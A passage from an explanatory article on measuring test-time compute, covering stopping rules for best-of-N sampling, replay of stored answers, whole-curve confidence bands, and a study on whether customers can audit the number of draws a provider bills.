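| 16 | 16.1 | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |

Batches of four give the shortest average wait, but take 58% more draws than drawing one at a time. The slowest cases differ even more than the averages. With single draws, the average wait is 15 minutes, but about one question in 25 takes more than 41 minutes. A developer who has promised users an answer within 15 minutes couldn't use single draws.

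These times apply to an otherwise idle processor, where three extra draws add little time. If other users' requests already fill the processor, those draws displace other work. Savings within a single chain of reasoning are simpler to measure, because a shorter chain also finishes sooner. When Dong and colleagues ran their policies with Qwen3-8B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the average response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens generated.

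### Replaying stored answers

Researchers usually generate the answers once and replay them, because generating new answers for every rule at every threshold would take an enormous number of draws. For each question, they shuffle the stored answers, apply the rule to them one by one, and record where it stops and whether the returned answer is correct. They repeat this with many random orders and average the results. Every rule uses the same stored answers, so a difference between rules can't come from one happening to get a better set.

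Replay gives the right result if the rule controls only when to stop. For a single chain of reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues state that replay with the same text, settings and verifier outputs leads to the same stopping decisions as a live run, provided the method doesn't change the reasoning that follows. Shuffling separate draws also requires the draws to be independent. Shuffling isn't valid for a system that revises its answer, shows the generator the verifier's feedback or raises the temperature after a rejection, because later answers then depend on earlier ones. Such a system needs complete recorded runs, replayed in their original order.

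Replay also needs enough stored answers. If the generator solves a question 2% of the time, 32 stored answers contain no correct one 52% of the time, and replay then treats the question as unsolvable, however many orders the researcher tries. Drawing from the store with replacement allows larger budgets, but most of the draws at large budgets repeat earlier answers. With 100 stored answers, the highest-scoring one turns up within 64 draws 47% of the time and within 256 draws 92% of the time.

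In *Knowing When to Stop: Bayesian Optimal Stopping for LLM Evaluations*, Pilditch (2026) used a related method at the UK AI Security Institute to test a rule for ending a benchmark early. Pilditch ran every planned trial, about 2,000 in each of nine settings, and noted where the rule would have stopped. It would have skipped 57 to 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full and early-stopped scores come from the same trials, so only the stopping can explain the difference. However, the questions have to be in random order, because if the easy ones came first, stopping early would make the score too high.

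Replay can't measure everything that matters in live use. Wang and colleagues note that their replayed costs don't show whether a provider stops charging as soon as the system cancels a request, or how much delay the checks add. A live trial on a small sample can test both. The saving from the looped model described earlier is also simulated and hasn't yet been achieved in practice.

### Error bands for a whole curve

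A developer who picks the budget where a curve levels off has compared every point on the curve, but an ordinary 95% interval applies to one point chosen in advance. If a curve had 64 points with independent errors, all 64 intervals would contain their true values only 4% of the time. Errors at neighboring points are very similar, so the real figure is much higher, but it is still below 95%.

Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, a September 2026 paper, calculate a band that covers the whole curve at once. With 95% probability, the true accuracy of best-of-N lies inside the band at every N, so the developer can pick any N after looking. Their method works in pairs of rounds:

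1. Draw two fresh sequences of answers to every question.
2. For each N, note whether best-of-N would return a correct answer from each sequence.
3. Calculate the band, using how often the two sequences disagree as a measure of randomness.
4. Drop every N whose interval is narrow enough. Once the largest values of N are settled, draw shorter sequences.

This is efficient because it visits every question equally often. In their data, about three quarters of the variance at N = 64 came from differences in difficulty between questions. That variance doesn't matter when measuring accuracy on a fixed list of questions, and comparing two sequences for the same question removes it.

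A test of the method on 100 MMLU-Pro questions with GPT-6 Luna used the model's own confidence as the score. Certifying the curve up to N = 64 to within about 3.1 points either way took an average of 79,133 answers, which cost $1.91. A conventional design would have needed 192,000 answers. One sequence of 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in all, is enough to plot the curve but not to determine how accurate it is.

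Even this band is wide compared with many of the differences between stopping rules. Accuracy rose from 73.6% with one draw to 76.7% with 64, a gain about as large as the margin of error. Differences of a point or less are common in this field, and confirming them would take far more answers.

The band also applies only to those 100 questions. To cover new questions from the same source, Sarkar and Baichoo widen it by an amount that depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions and 64 budgets, this adds about 20 points on each side and lowers the confidence to 90%. More answers to the same questions can't reduce this added width.

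The experiments certify curves for fixed numbers of draws. The proof requires only that the first N answers determine whether the result at N is correct, so it should also cover a stopping rule with a fixed threshold and a limit of N draws. The band would then show the rule's accuracy at each limit, but the researcher would have to estimate the rule's average compute separately.

### Can a customer trust the reported draws?

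Developers who run their own models can count the draws themselves. Customers of a commercial service usually rely on the provider's figure, and a provider that charges per draw earns more by making more draws.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, September 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can add unnecessary draws to a majority vote even if it publishes the stopping rule and every answer so that customers can check when it stopped. The record it reports can still follow the published rule and avoid looking suspicious enough to fail a strong statistical audit of a single question.

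In the simulations, the overcount was small on most questions and very large on a few. On AIME problems, the median was 3 to 5 extra answers for the three models in the main results, while the mean was 70 to 101. A customer who checks a few typical bills could therefore miss most of the overcharging. The overcount was greatest on questions where the model's two most common answers were almost equally frequent, which are also questions where an honest provider would need many draws.

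An auditor who combines evidence from many questions would be more likely to catch a provider that overcounts often. For open models, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could confirm what the provider ran, but Qiu and colleagues expect this to be difficult or impossible for models whose details are secret. The paper shows that overcounting is possible and profitable, but gives no evidence that any provider does it.

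Customers can still compare services without trusting the count. They can send each one the same questions with known answers and plot accuracy against the amount billed, which includes the charge for any unnecessary draws. A flat fee per answer would remove the provider's reason to add draws but give it a reason to stop too early, so customers would still have to measure accuracy.
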